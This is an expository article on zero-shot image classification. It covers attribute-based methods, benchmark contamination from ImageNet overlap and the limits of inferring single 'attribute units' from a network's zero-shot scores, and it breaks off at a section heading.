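# Zero-shot learning as a test of what a trained network has abstracted: methods and limitations

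## Zero-shot learning, learned features and single units

Zero-shot learning is a machine learning problem in which a model must identify a class without having had any labelled training examples of it. In the usual example, a model is trained on photographs of horses and tigers but none labelled "zebra". If a person supplies the description "has hooves, has stripes", a model that detects those features can match the animal to the name. Researchers posed the problem in 2008 as "dataless classification" for text and "zero-data learning" for images. The present name dates from 2009.

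The original motive for zero-shot learning was a shortage of labelled images. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, pointed out that the world contains tens of thousands of object classes and that people had collected labelled images for very few of them. Zero-shot learning can also test what a network has learned. A network that can identify a class it never trained on must be reusing something it learned from other classes, perhaps a feature for stripes learned from images of tigers. Some researchers attribute this transfer to particular neurons. Judging such claims requires knowing how a network represents an image and how a zero-shot method uses that representation.

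### Layers, units and directions

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each containing many units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the unit's activation. In a convolutional layer, common in image classifiers, "unit" here means a channel, which is one small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A channel therefore produces a map of activations, which researchers often average into a single number. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled images, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to.

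Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, use a standard description of a trained classifier as two parts. The first part turns an image $x$ into a list of activations $h(x)$, the last layer before the output. The second part holds one row of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score:

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) = \sum_i w_{c,i}\, h_i(x)$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. "Features" in this literature usually means the list $h(x)$. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), this list has 2,048 activations per image, taken from ResNet-101, a widely used network with 101 layers.

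A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and each row $w_c$ is one. In a layer of three units with activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the direction with weights (0.5, −1, 1) gives 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives 0.5, the activation of the middle unit, so a single unit is the special case of a direction with one non-zero weight. A layer can carry information about stripes along a direction that spreads over hundreds of units, without having a "stripe" unit. Heyden and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction and that the activations for an image are roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts in it. The hypothesis does not require any of those directions to coincide with a unit.

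### Seen classes, unseen classes and side information

A seen class appears in the labelled training data of the model under test, and an unseen class does not. The classifier above has no row of weights for an unseen class, so it cannot output that class's name. To link unseen classes to seen ones, a model needs side information, which is a set of descriptions covering both. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, list attributes, text descriptions and class hierarchies among the possible kinds of side information. An attribute is a nameable property that several classes share, such as "striped" or "has hooves".

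The best-known dataset of this kind is Animals with Attributes, which Lampert and colleagues assembled for their 2009 experiments. According to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), it has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 numeric attribute values for each kind. The standard split has 40 seen classes and 10 unseen classes. People assigned the values to whole classes, not single images, which saves a lot of labelling but causes problems with atypical animals. *Attribute Attention for Semantic Disambiguation in Zero Shot Learning* (2019) gives the value for "spots" as 100 for the dalmatian and 21.2 for the pig, so a method that relies on these values will tend to classify a spotted pig as a dalmatian.

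Another limit of side information, which no method can fully avoid, is that the properties defining an unseen class must be largely familiar from the seen classes. Heyden and colleagues fit a linear map from the text descriptions of seen classes to their weight rows, then use it to build a row of weights for an unseen class from its description. The map sends any component of the new description that is absent from all the seen descriptions to zero. On four datasets, accuracy on unseen classes fell as this component grew.

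### Direct attribute prediction

Lampert and colleagues introduced a method, direct attribute prediction, that shows the logic of the whole field in its simplest form. It has four steps:

1. For each attribute, train a detector on images of the seen classes. The detector takes the features of an image and outputs the probability that the attribute is present.
2. Write down the signature of each unseen class, a list of which attributes it has.
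3. Run all the detectors on a new image.
4. Score each unseen class by how well the detector outputs match its signature, and choose the best match.

Xian and colleagues give the scoring rule as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

where $M$ is the number of attributes and $a_m^c$ is the value of attribute $m$ in the signature of class $c$. The numerator is the probability, given the image, that the attribute has this value. The denominator is how often the value occurs among the seen classes, so that a match on a rare attribute counts for more than a match on one that nearly every animal has.

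Here is a made-up case with two attributes.

| Class | Status | Stripes | Hooves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | seen | no | yes |
| Tiger | seen | yes | no |
| Polar bear | seen | no | no |
| Zebra | unseen | yes | yes |
| Seal | unseen | no | no |

A third of the seen classes have stripes, and a third have hooves. Suppose the stripe detector outputs 0.8 and the hoof detector outputs 0.7 for a photograph of a zebra. The score for zebra is (0.8 ÷ ⅓) × (0.7 ÷ ⅓) = 2.4 × 2.1 = 5.04. The score for seal, which lacks both attributes, is (0.2 ÷ ⅔) × (0.3 ÷ ⅔) = 0.3 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14. Zebra has the higher score, so the method labels the photograph "zebra", even though that class had no training images.

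The table includes the polar bear because, with only horses and tigers, every image would show either stripes or hooves, never both, and the two detectors would train on the same images with the labels swapped. A picture that scored 0.8 for stripes would score about 0.2 for hooves, and no picture could score high on both. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, raise the same difficulty when they ask how a model could learn "furry" and "brown" separately from images of only furry brown bears. Even with the polar bear added, the tiger is the only striped animal in the table, so the "stripe detector" is effectively a tiger detector. It works on zebras only to the extent that whatever it learned from tigers is also present in zebras. Real datasets reduce the problem by having several seen classes for most attributes, but they do not remove it.

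Direct attribute prediction reached 40.5% accuracy on the 10 unseen animals, according to *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Gao, 2016), a set of course slides on the 2009 paper. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary classifier trained on images of those animals reached 65.9%.

Akata and colleagues criticise the method on two counts. Multiplying the probabilities treats attributes as independent, which they generally are not, and the detectors learn to predict attributes when the task is to predict classes. Their alternative, attribute label embedding (ALE), learns a single matrix $W$ that scores how well an image fits a class description $a_c$:

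$$F(x, c) = h(x)^{\top} W a_c$$

Training pushes the score of the correct seen class above the scores of the wrong ones. The product $W a_c$ is a row of class weights like $w_c$ above, but it comes from a description, so it exists for unseen classes too. Xian and colleagues compared the two methods on Animals with Attributes 2, a newer collection of images with the same classes and attributes. Direct attribute prediction scored 46.1% on the unseen classes, and ALE scored 62.5%.

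### When seen and unseen classes compete

In the tests described so far, the model chooses only among unseen classes. This makes the task easier than ordinary use, where it isn't known in advance that the next animal will belong to a new class. In generalised zero-shot learning, the test images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the model may answer with any of them.

In the toy example, suppose that the stripe detector, having trained on orange tigers, outputs only 0.3 for a second zebra photograph, while the hoof detector again outputs 0.7. Zebra scores 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 and seal about 0.47, so the answer is correct under the ordinary zero-shot test. But horse, a seen class with hooves and no stripes, scores 1.05 × 2.1 ≈ 2.21, so the answer becomes "horse" if seen classes are included.

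Real methods fail in this way on a large scale. When Xian and colleagues let all 50 animals compete, the accuracy of direct attribute prediction on unseen classes dropped from 46.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy on seen classes was 84.7%. ALE dropped from 62.5% to 14.0%, with 81.8% on seen classes. To summarise such pairs in one number they use the harmonic mean of seen accuracy $S$ and unseen accuracy $U$:

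$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

For ALE this gives 2 × 81.8 × 14.0 ÷ (81.8 + 14.0) ≈ 23.9. The ordinary average would be 47.9, which obscures the low accuracy on unseen classes. $H$ stays low unless both accuracies are reasonably high, and for direct attribute prediction it is zero. *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) still finds that many methods have far higher accuracy on seen classes than on unseen ones.

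A low $H$ does not prove that the features fail to transfer. ALE's 62.5% and 14.0% come from the same features and the same matrix $W$, and only the list of permitted answers changed. The drop is partly due to scores for seen and unseen classes being on different scales. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Semantic Prompt Collaboration for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, correct for this by adding a constant to the score of every unseen class before choosing the highest-scoring class. Changing that constant can change $H$ without changing any of the network's units.

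### New classes, new domains and new combinations

A test input can have a new class, a new domain, or a new combination of the two. A domain is a group of inputs that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or one language. For a network trained on photographs of horses and tigers and on sketches of horses, a photograph of a zebra has a new class, and an oil painting of a horse has a new domain. A sketch of a tiger is a new combination, because tigers and sketches both occur in the training data but never together.

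Only the zebra requires side information, because the network already has an output for "tiger". The sketch tests whether the features that identify tigers in photographs also identify them in line drawings. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. A network could recognise tigers in any style but have learned no features that help with zebras, or it could transfer stripes from tigers to zebras in photographs but fail on every sketch. In *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) likewise distinguish new concepts from changes in the inputs and differences between domains, and count zero-shot learning among the hardest of these tests.

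### From a zero-shot score to a single unit

The argument from zero-shot results to claims about neurons runs through three steps:

1. The model succeeds on unseen classes.
2. So its features are general, meaning that they capture properties which many classes share.
3. So a particular unit, such as a "stripe" unit, holds the abstraction.

Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. Establishing success requires accuracy clearly above chance and test classes that are absent from the labelled data used to train any part of the model. The second condition is easy to break because most zero-shot methods take their features from a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Xian and colleagues insist that classes used in this earlier training count as seen. Zebra, for example, is one of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet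 training set, so a zebra test on such a network is not truly zero-shot.

Inferring from zero-shot success that a network has learned general features is harder, because the score also depends on the side information and the method that joins it to the features. ALE beat direct attribute prediction by 16 percentage points with identical features and attributes. The 40.5% accuracy reported in 2009, four times chance, involved no learned features, since Lampert and colleagues used hand-designed image measurements. The inference needs a comparison in which only the features change. Xian and colleagues provide one for direct attribute prediction on SUN, a dataset of scenes, where accuracy was 22.1% with hand-designed features and 38.9% with features from ResNet-101. The difference is better evidence about the network than either figure alone, though it leaves open how much of the gain comes from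 the breadth of ImageNet. Sylvain and colleagues regard ImageNet training as a nuisance for such questions and propose "zero-shot learning from scratch", in which the model may learn only from the training classes of the dataset under test.

A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the named attributes. If zebras and horses both stand on grass, a detector for "has hooves" may partly be a detector for grass. *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* suggests that mismatches between a class description and particular images, such as when something blocks the view of the animal, may lead models to rely on such background cues. Ruling this out requires test images that show the attribute without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the attribute.

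Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015) report what they call "Attribute Centric Nodes" in convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. Such a finding, even combined with a good zero-shot score, does not show that these units produced the transfer. An attribute detector usually takes input from all the units in a layer, 2,048 of them in ResNet-101. Its accuracy can be the same whether it puts all its weight on one unit or a little on each, so accuracy alone cannot show which units the detector relies on.

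Evidence that a unit represents stripes begins with selectivity, which is how much more strongly the unit responds to striped things than to others. The response should hold across several striped classes, including ones outside the training data, because a unit that responds only to tigers may be detecting some other feature of tigers. The unit's selectivity should also compare well with that of other units and directions in the same layer. Selectivity shows only that the unit carries the information, and the network or the zero-shot classifier may not use it. Testing for use requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring accuracy again. If the unit matters for stripes in particular, accuracy should fall more on striped unseen classes than on plain ones, and more than it does after removing other units with similar activity. A null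 result is harder to interpret, because another unit may carry the same information and prevent accuracy from falling.

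## Attribute units and zero-shot recognition in an object classifier

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes* (2014), Ozeki and Okatani searched for attribute units in an object classifier trained only on class names. They then used the same network for zero-shot learning, so their study contains both a "stripe" unit and a zero-shot score. They conjectured that a network that learns to classify objects well might develop something like attributes. They reasoned that attributes help with new classes if they describe many classes compactly while keeping them apart, and that a good internal representation in an object classifier has to do much the same.

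Ozeki and Okatani used the DeCAF software package to run a network that had learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has five convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The fc7 layer has 4,096 units and feeds directly into the 1,000 outputs. The researchers froze the network and ran it on the photographs in Animals with Attributes, using yes-or-no labels for each animal's 85 attributes. They recorded each unit's weighted sum before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so a "response" in their study can be negative. They also trained a similar network, and its results were practically the same.

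### The overlap of two histograms

To measure how well a unit separates images with an attribute from images without it, Ozeki and Okatani drew two histograms of the unit's responses, one for each group of images. They scaled both to a total area of 1 and computed the area that the two share:

$$s = \sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)$$

Here $p_b$ is the fraction of images with the attribute, out of all images with it, whose response falls in bin $b$, and $q_b$ is the corresponding fraction for images without it. The value of $s$ is 0 when the histograms do not overlap, so that the unit separates the two groups completely, and 1 when they coincide, so that the response carries no information about the attribute.

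Suppose the responses are divided into four bins, from low to high. The striped images fall into them in the proportions 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%, and the plain images in the proportions 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The smaller proportions in each bin are 0%, 10%, 15% and 5%, which add up to $s$ = 0.30. If there are equal numbers of striped and plain images, the best guess for an image is whichever group is more common in its bin. This guess is right for a fraction $1 - s/2$ of the images, or 85% in this example.

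A unit that responds less to striped animals than to plain ones can have as low an $s$ as one that responds more, because $s$ does not depend on the direction of the difference. For each attribute, Ozeki and Okatani searched all 4,096 units of fc7 and kept the one with the lowest $s$.

### How well single units did

"Skimmer" and "plankton", which both concern feeding, had the lowest values, at 0.145 each. "Flippers" (0.277) and "hands" (0.286) were next, and "stripes" was eighth lowest (0.363). The highest values were for "smart" (0.752), "fierce" (0.754), "smelly" (0.756), "gray" (0.767) and "black" (0.774).

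Ozeki and Okatani thought it more natural for an attribute to correspond to a combination of units than to a single one, so they trained a linear probe for each attribute. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a frozen network's responses as input. Each probe could use all 4,096 units. They trained the probes on the 40 seen animals of the standard split and tested them on the 10 held-out ones. The table below compares some of the results with the single-unit values, with $s$ converted into an accuracy.

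| Attribute | Lowest $s$ of any fc7 unit | Accuracy of that unit, $1 - s/2$ | Accuracy of a probe on all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 0.145 | 93% | 94% |
| Hands | 0.286 | 86% | 96% |
| Stripes | 0.363 | 82% | 88% |
| Blue | 0.386 | 81% | 85% |
| Furry | 0.501 | 75% | 80% |
| Spots | 0.742 | 63% | 53% |
| Smart | 0.752 | 62% | 68% |
| Black | 0.774 | 61% | 59% |

The probes do better on most of these attributes, but the two accuracy columns are not strictly comparable. Only the single-unit accuracies are calculated as if equal numbers of images had and lacked the attribute, which matters when few of the ten held-out animals have it. The probe for "flys" scored 99.9%, but the dataset's only flying animal, the bat, is not among the ten, so a probe that always answered "no" would do just as well. The single units had a different advantage, because Ozeki and Okatani chose and scored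 them on the same images of all 50 animals. It is therefore hard to judge from these numbers how much a direction gains over the best single unit.

Visual attributes mostly had lower values of $s$ than non-visual ones such as temperament. Ozeki and Okatani took this as support for their conjecture, because a network that learns from photographs should pick up what photographs show. But "swims" (0.366) and "walks" (0.421) had low values even though they describe behaviour, and some visible attributes, including "spots", "gray" and "black", had values among the highest.

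Ozeki and Okatani blame the labels for the poor result on "black". The dataset labels sheep as black because some sheep are black, so a unit loses accuracy when it correctly gives a low response to a white sheep. The labels are older than the image dataset. According to ISTA, the table of animals and attributes comes from a 1991 cognitive science paper, *Default probability*.

The rarity of some colours may be a further explanation. "Blue", "red", "orange" and "yellow", which are rare in mammals, have the better values, between 0.386 and 0.454, while "white", "brown", "gray" and "black" lie between 0.675 and 0.774. A unit can do well on a rare colour by responding to a handful of species, whether or not it responds to the colour itself.

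### Differences between layers

Ozeki and Okatani repeated the search in earlier layers. In the convolutional ones they took each channel's highest response anywhere in the image, because a property such as stripes can appear at any position. The results fell into three rough patterns:

- For "hands", separation was poor in the early layers and improved steeply in the later ones.
- For "blue", it was already good in the early layers and stayed good.
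- For "smart" and "smelly", it was poor throughout.

"Stripes" fell between "hands" and "blue". No attribute became harder to separate in later layers. Ozeki and Okatani explain the patterns by how hard each attribute is to extract, since an early layer can extract colour but body shape takes several stages of processing.

This is plausible, but the size of the search also changed from layer to layer. The first layer has 96 channels, the middle ones have 256 or 384, and fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. The best of 4,096 candidates will usually look better than the best of 96, even if the candidates are no better on average. Some of the improvement between the convolutional layers and fc6 could come from this alone. The larger search cannot explain why "blue" does well early on, where there are the fewest candidates, or why "smart" still does badly with 4,096 units.

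### Species and backgrounds that stand in for attributes

A low $s$ shows that a unit separates the animals that have an attribute from those that do not, but not which property of the images the unit responds to. To find out, Ozeki and Okatani looked at images sampled from the top and bottom 0.5% of the unit's responses, about 150 images each.

The top images for the "hands" unit showed primates. In this dataset only primates have the attribute "hands", so a unit that detects monkey faces, or primates in general, would score as well as one that detects hands. Ozeki and Okatani doubt that the unit detects hands.

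"Skimmer" and "plankton" belong only to animals that live in water, such as whales. Ozeki and Okatani point out that detecting blue, or the ocean, might be enough to predict them. A detector for the shape of a whale would do equally well. These two attributes are not visual, and their scores, the best in the study, are probably the least informative about attribute units. Ozeki and Okatani suggest that surroundings also explain the good results for "swims" and "walks".

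The "blue" unit responded strongly to photographs of killer whales. The dataset does not label killer whales as blue, so these responses counted as errors, though Ozeki and Okatani consider them correct as judgements of colour. Killer whales are black and white, so the blue in the photographs is presumably water. The unit may well detect blue, but the attribute is supposed to describe the animal's colour.

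The best example is the "stripes" unit. Its top images showed zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks, which differ in habitat, shape and family. Ozeki and Okatani could see nothing that these animals share except stripes, and concluded that the unit very probably detects a striped texture.

Confusions of this sort are not limited to single units. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) explain in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that training can settle on any direction that separates the images with an attribute from those without it, which is why a detector can confuse "furry" with "brown". This may do little harm in ordinary object recognition, because brown and furry will still occur together in the same classes. It is riskier in zero-shot learning, because a new class can have one attribute without the other. With 85 yes-or-no attributes there are $2^{85}$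 possible combinations, about 4 × 10²⁵, and 50 animals can show at most 50 of them.

Jayaraman and colleagues propose training all the detectors together, with a penalty on the weights that discourages unrelated attributes from using the same image features but lets related ones, such as two colours, share them. Even if every furry animal in the training images is brown, the penalty pushes the "furry" detector towards texture and the "brown" detector towards colour. This can improve new detectors, but it does not show what an existing unit in a frozen network responds to.

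Labels that show where each attribute appears can help separate a unit's response to an attribute from its response to a class. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset that outlines each attribute's region in each image. A researcher can use the outlines to cover the stripes on an animal, then cover everything except the stripes, and compare the effects on a unit. Attributes and classes are still closely linked in RIVAL10, since a linear classifier given only an image's attributes identifies its class with 93.3% accuracy.

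### Choosing the best of 4,096 units

A unit can also appear to detect an attribute by chance. For each of the 85 attributes, Ozeki and Okatani picked the best of 4,096 units and scored it on the same images they had used to pick it. They used the split into 40 and 10 animals for the probes and the zero-shot test, but not for this search.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much luck could contribute. Suppose that each unit ranks the 50 animals in a random order, independently of the other units, and that an attribute belongs to $k$ of the animals. The unit separates the attribute perfectly if those $k$ animals take the top $k$ places or the bottom $k$ places, since $s$ ignores direction. There are $\binom{50}{k}$ equally likely sets of places for them, and two of these sets count as a success. The expected number of perfect units is therefore

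$$4096 \times \frac{2}{\binom{50}{k}}$$

| Animals with the attribute | Possible sets of places | Expected number of perfect units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 164 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 0.004 |

If only two animals share an attribute, a search through 4,096 random units would find about seven perfect "attribute units". If three share it, the search would find one in roughly a third of attempts. With five, perfect separation by luck is very unlikely.

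Real units do not behave like this. They respond similarly to animals that look alike, so two whales often rank next to each other, while a bat and a giraffe rarely do. An attribute shared by a few close relatives is therefore easier to separate than the calculation implies, and one shared by a few unrelated animals is harder. Real units also resemble one another, which by itself would not change the average of 6.7 but would make the number of successful units vary more, with many for some pairs of animals and none for others. The network's training was also not random with respect to these animals, since 17 of the 50 are among its 1,000 ImageNet classes.

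The calculation also treats each animal as a single point, whereas photographs of one animal produce a wide range of responses. A unit can therefore rank the animals perfectly by their average response and still have histograms that overlap a great deal. For example, if only the bat has the attribute "flys", about 164 random units should rank the bat first or last, yet the lowest $s$ for that attribute in the real network was 0.481. So the figures in the table don't estimate how many of the reported units are flukes, but they do show which attributes units are most likely to match by chance.

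Stripes are less exposed to this problem because at least four animals in the dataset have them. Kinship doesn't explain the result for stripes either, though it might for whales or primates. But an $s$ of 0.363 is far from perfect separation, and imperfect separation is much more likely to occur by chance. Among 4,096 random units, about 7.5 would rank all four animals that share an attribute in the top ten, or all four in the bottom ten.

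The top images are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ozeki and Okatani selected the unit because its responses separate striped animals from the rest, so striped animals were likely to appear at one end of its range whatever the reason for the separation. A unit with separate inputs for zebras, tigers and skunks, but none for stripes themselves, could produce the same top images.

Two additions to the study would have addressed most of these problems. One is to choose the unit using some of the striped animals, then compute $s$ on others and a new set of plain animals. The other is to shuffle the attribute labels among the 50 animals, repeat the whole search many times, and see how often the best unit for a shuffled attribute reaches 0.363. Photographs of striped shirts or awnings would help distinguish a stripe detector from a detector for several striped species. The same checks apply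 to other units that researchers select from a large layer because they match an attribute, such as the "Attribute Centric Nodes" that Escorcia and colleagues described a year later.

### The zero-shot test

Ozeki and Okatani suspected that the network had also learned useful properties that have no name. To test this, they treated all 4,096 responses in fc7 as attributes and tried to use them to recognise the ten held-out animals. Nobody can specify what values a giant panda should have on 4,096 unnamed attributes, so they needed another kind of side information.

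They took it from Yu, Cao and colleagues, who had faced the same problem in *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013). According to their supplement, *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013), ten people each chose the five seen animals that look most like each held-out animal. Averaging their choices gives a table $S$ with 10 rows and 40 columns, in which $S_{cj}$ is the fraction of people who chose seen animal $j$ for held-out animal $c$.

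The test itself had four steps:

1. Record the responses of all 4,096 units to every image of the 40 seen animals.
2. For a new image, take each unit in turn and find the closest response that the unit gave to any image of seen animal $j$. Square the difference between the two responses, and add up the squares over all the units to get a distance $d_j$.
3. Use $1/d_j$ as the similarity between the new image and animal $j$. This gives 40 similarities.
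4. Compare them with each row of human ratings and choose the held-out animal whose row fits best.

The scoring rule in the last step includes some scaling. If every person chose exactly five animals, all the rows of $S$ have the same total, and the rule reduces to

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \sum_{j=1}^{40} \frac{S_{cj}}{d_j}$$

In a made-up case with three seen animals, each person chooses two. A new photograph has similarities of 0.5 to the grizzly bear, 0.4 to the polar bear and 0.2 to the Siamese cat. The ratings, in the same order, are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 for the giant panda and 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for the Persian cat. The giant panda scores 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.86 and the Persian cat scores 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.64, so the answer is "giant panda".

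Ozeki and Okatani compare their results with earlier ones on the same dataset:

| Method | Attributes | Image features | Accuracy on the ten held-out animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampert and colleagues | 85 named | hand-designed | 40.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 200 designed by an algorithm | hand-designed | 46.94% |
| Yu and colleagues, adaptive version | 200 designed by an algorithm | hand-designed | 48.30% |
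| Ozeki and Okatani, negative responses set to zero | 4,096 units | learned | 59.14% |
| Ozeki and Okatani, full responses | 4,096 units | learned | 62.40% |

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues builds attributes that group the seen animals by how similar their images are. Some of these attributes have an obvious name, such as small land animals versus ocean animals, and others do not. The adaptive version also uses human ratings of the ten held-out animals to design the attributes, which tailors them to those animals. Ozeki and Okatani therefore regard 46.94% as the right comparison for their 62.40%.

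The gain of about 15 percentage points is large, but it is unclear whether it comes from better attributes. The earlier methods used hand-designed image measurements, and Ozeki and Okatani acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison may be unfair because those methods could also have used the network's responses. Later results support this concern. ISTA (2017) lists 57.1% for direct attribute prediction on the same dataset and original split, using the same 85 named attributes but with features from ResNet-101. Named attributes thus come much closer to 62.40% when they are predicted from learned features. Both figures may overstate zero-shot learning because some of the ten animals, including the giant panda, are ImageNet classes.

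The ratings also contribute a lot. They record which animals look alike, so the network only has to represent a photograph of a giant panda as more similar to photographs of bears than to photographs of cats. This does not require a property that people would recognise as an attribute, and a layer whose units measured only resemblance to particular animals might do well on the same test. The result supports the claim that fc7 preserves visual similarity between animals, including animals outside the 40 that supplied the comparison images. This is a form of transfer, but it does not show that the layer represents animals by reusable properties.

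The zero-shot score is even weaker evidence about the "stripe" unit, which supplies only one of the 4,096 terms in each distance. Also, of the four striped species among the unit's top images, only the raccoon is one of the ten held-out animals. Ozeki and Okatani did not repeat the test without the "stripe" unit, or with that unit alone, so the layer's 62.40% score does not show whether the unit helped.

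## How much of a zero-shot score comes from the network's own features

The network's features, the human ratings and the network's earlier training on some of the ten test animals could all have contributed to the 62.40% that Ozeki and Okatani reported. Any zero-shot score can combine the effects of features, side information such as these ratings, and earlier exposure to the test classes. Several groups have audited zero-shot benchmarks to measure how much the last two contribute.

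### Test classes that were already in ImageNet

Xian and colleagues compared the test classes of the standard benchmarks with the 1,000 classes in the usual ImageNet training set. Six of the ten held-out animals in Animals with Attributes were among those 1,000: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. Every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest. Ozeki and Okatani tested on the same ten animals.

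Xian and colleagues therefore drew up a new split for each dataset, with as many test classes as before but none from the ImageNet list. They ran 13 methods on the old and new splits, using the same ResNet-101 features throughout. The table below shows their results, averaged over the 13 methods. CUB is a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, and aPY has 32 classes of animals and objects.

| Dataset | Old test classes also in ImageNet | Mean accuracy, old split | Mean accuracy, new split |
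|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 6 of 10 | 69.3% | 53.0% |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Scores on the animals fell 16 points, while scores on the birds and scenes, which had little overlap with ImageNet, hardly changed. aPY doesn't fit this pattern, because more than half of its old test classes were in ImageNet and its average did not fall. The new splits also change which classes the methods have to tell apart, which can make a test easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ImageNet, so a change in score doesn't by itself measure how much earlier exposure helped.

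Individual methods differed a great deal, even though they all worked from the same features:

| Method | Animals, old split | Animals, new split | New split, all 50 animals allowed as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.7% | 54.1% | 1.1% |
| ALE | 80.3% | 62.5% | 14.0% |
| SYNC | 71.2% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| DEVISE | 68.6% | 59.7% | 17.1% |
| CONSE | 67.9% | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| SSE | 67.5% | 61.0% | 8.1% |

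All three columns give accuracy on the unseen animals. SAE was the best of the 13 methods on the old split but came eighth on the new one, where its 13-point lead over SSE became a 7-point deficit. The old benchmark could therefore rank two methods wrongly even when both used the same network.

Xian and colleagues also found that SYNC's published SUN result, 62.8%, used features from a network trained on MIT Places, whose scene classes overlap with SUN's test classes. With ImageNet features on the same split, SYNC scored 59.1%. Some of that difference may come from the advantage of training on scenes rather than from the overlap.

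### Zero-shot learning from scratch

The new splits keep ImageNet's classes out of the test, but the features still come from a network trained on over a million other photographs. Sylvain and colleagues proposed a stricter setting, zero-shot learning from scratch, which removes this influence too by letting the model learn only from the training split of the dataset it is tested on.

They trained small convolutional networks in this way and froze them. They then trained a second model to place class descriptions close to the features of matching images, and assigned each new image to the unseen class with the nearest description. On the splits of Xian and colleagues, the best networks reached 52.8% on the animals, 40.1% on the birds and 43.1% on the scenes, where guessing would give 10%, 2% and 1.4%. So a good deal of transfer is possible without outside data. ALE, with ImageNet features,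 scored 62.5%, 54.9% and 58.1% on the same splits, but it also used a much larger network, so the gap does not measure the contribution of ImageNet alone.

The more useful comparison is between networks trained on the same birds, with the same descriptions but different objectives. With one architecture, a network trained to name the seen birds scored 30.5% on the unseen ones. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, scored 12.1%. Class labels explain only part of this difference, because Deep InfoMax, which also learns without labels, scored 23.9%. It trains the features of small patches to be informative about the whole image. The best result, 40.1%, came from a variant that matches patches across images of the same class and is also trained to predict attributes from patches.

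*Zero-Shot Learning from scratch (ZFS)* (Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm, 2020) explains that patches might matter because the unseen birds have much the same parts as the seen ones, such as yellow beaks and black wings, in new combinations. A network that represents parts separately should be able to reuse them.

To test the idea, they trained linear probes to detect 15 body parts from the features at each position in an image. Networks that scored better on part detection tended to have higher zero-shot accuracy (correlation 0.73). But the relationship did not hold for networks trained to reconstruct images. Adding the attribute objective to a variational autoencoder raised its part score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.07 to 0.33, but its zero-shot accuracy rose only from 12.1% to 13.5%. Adding it to an ordinary classifier raised the part score from 0.20 to 0.37 and accuracy from 27.4% to 32.2%.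 Evidently, a network can contain information about parts without helping the zero-shot classifier much. One possible reason is that the probes use features from an intermediate layer, whereas the zero-shot classifier uses the final one.

Their second measure concerns compositionality, the extent to which a representation is a sum of reusable pieces. They give each attribute $i$ a vector $\eta_i$ and adjust these vectors so that, for an image $x$ with the set of attributes $D(x)$,

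$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i \in D(x)} \eta_i$$

In a compositional network, the features of a zebra would be close to the sum of the vectors for its attributes, such as stripes and hooves. The difference between the features and this sum, divided by the same error for randomly assigned attributes, is lower in more compositional networks. This ratio's correlation with zero-shot accuracy was −0.90 on the birds, −0.60 on the animals and −0.30 on the scenes.

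This supports the view that reusable features help transfer, but less strongly than the figure of −0.90 suggests, because the measure and the zero-shot test use the same attributes. Features that line up with those attributes will do well on both. Also, each vector $\eta_i$ is a direction, so a low error does not imply that any attribute has its own unit.

### A shortcut through the nearest seen class

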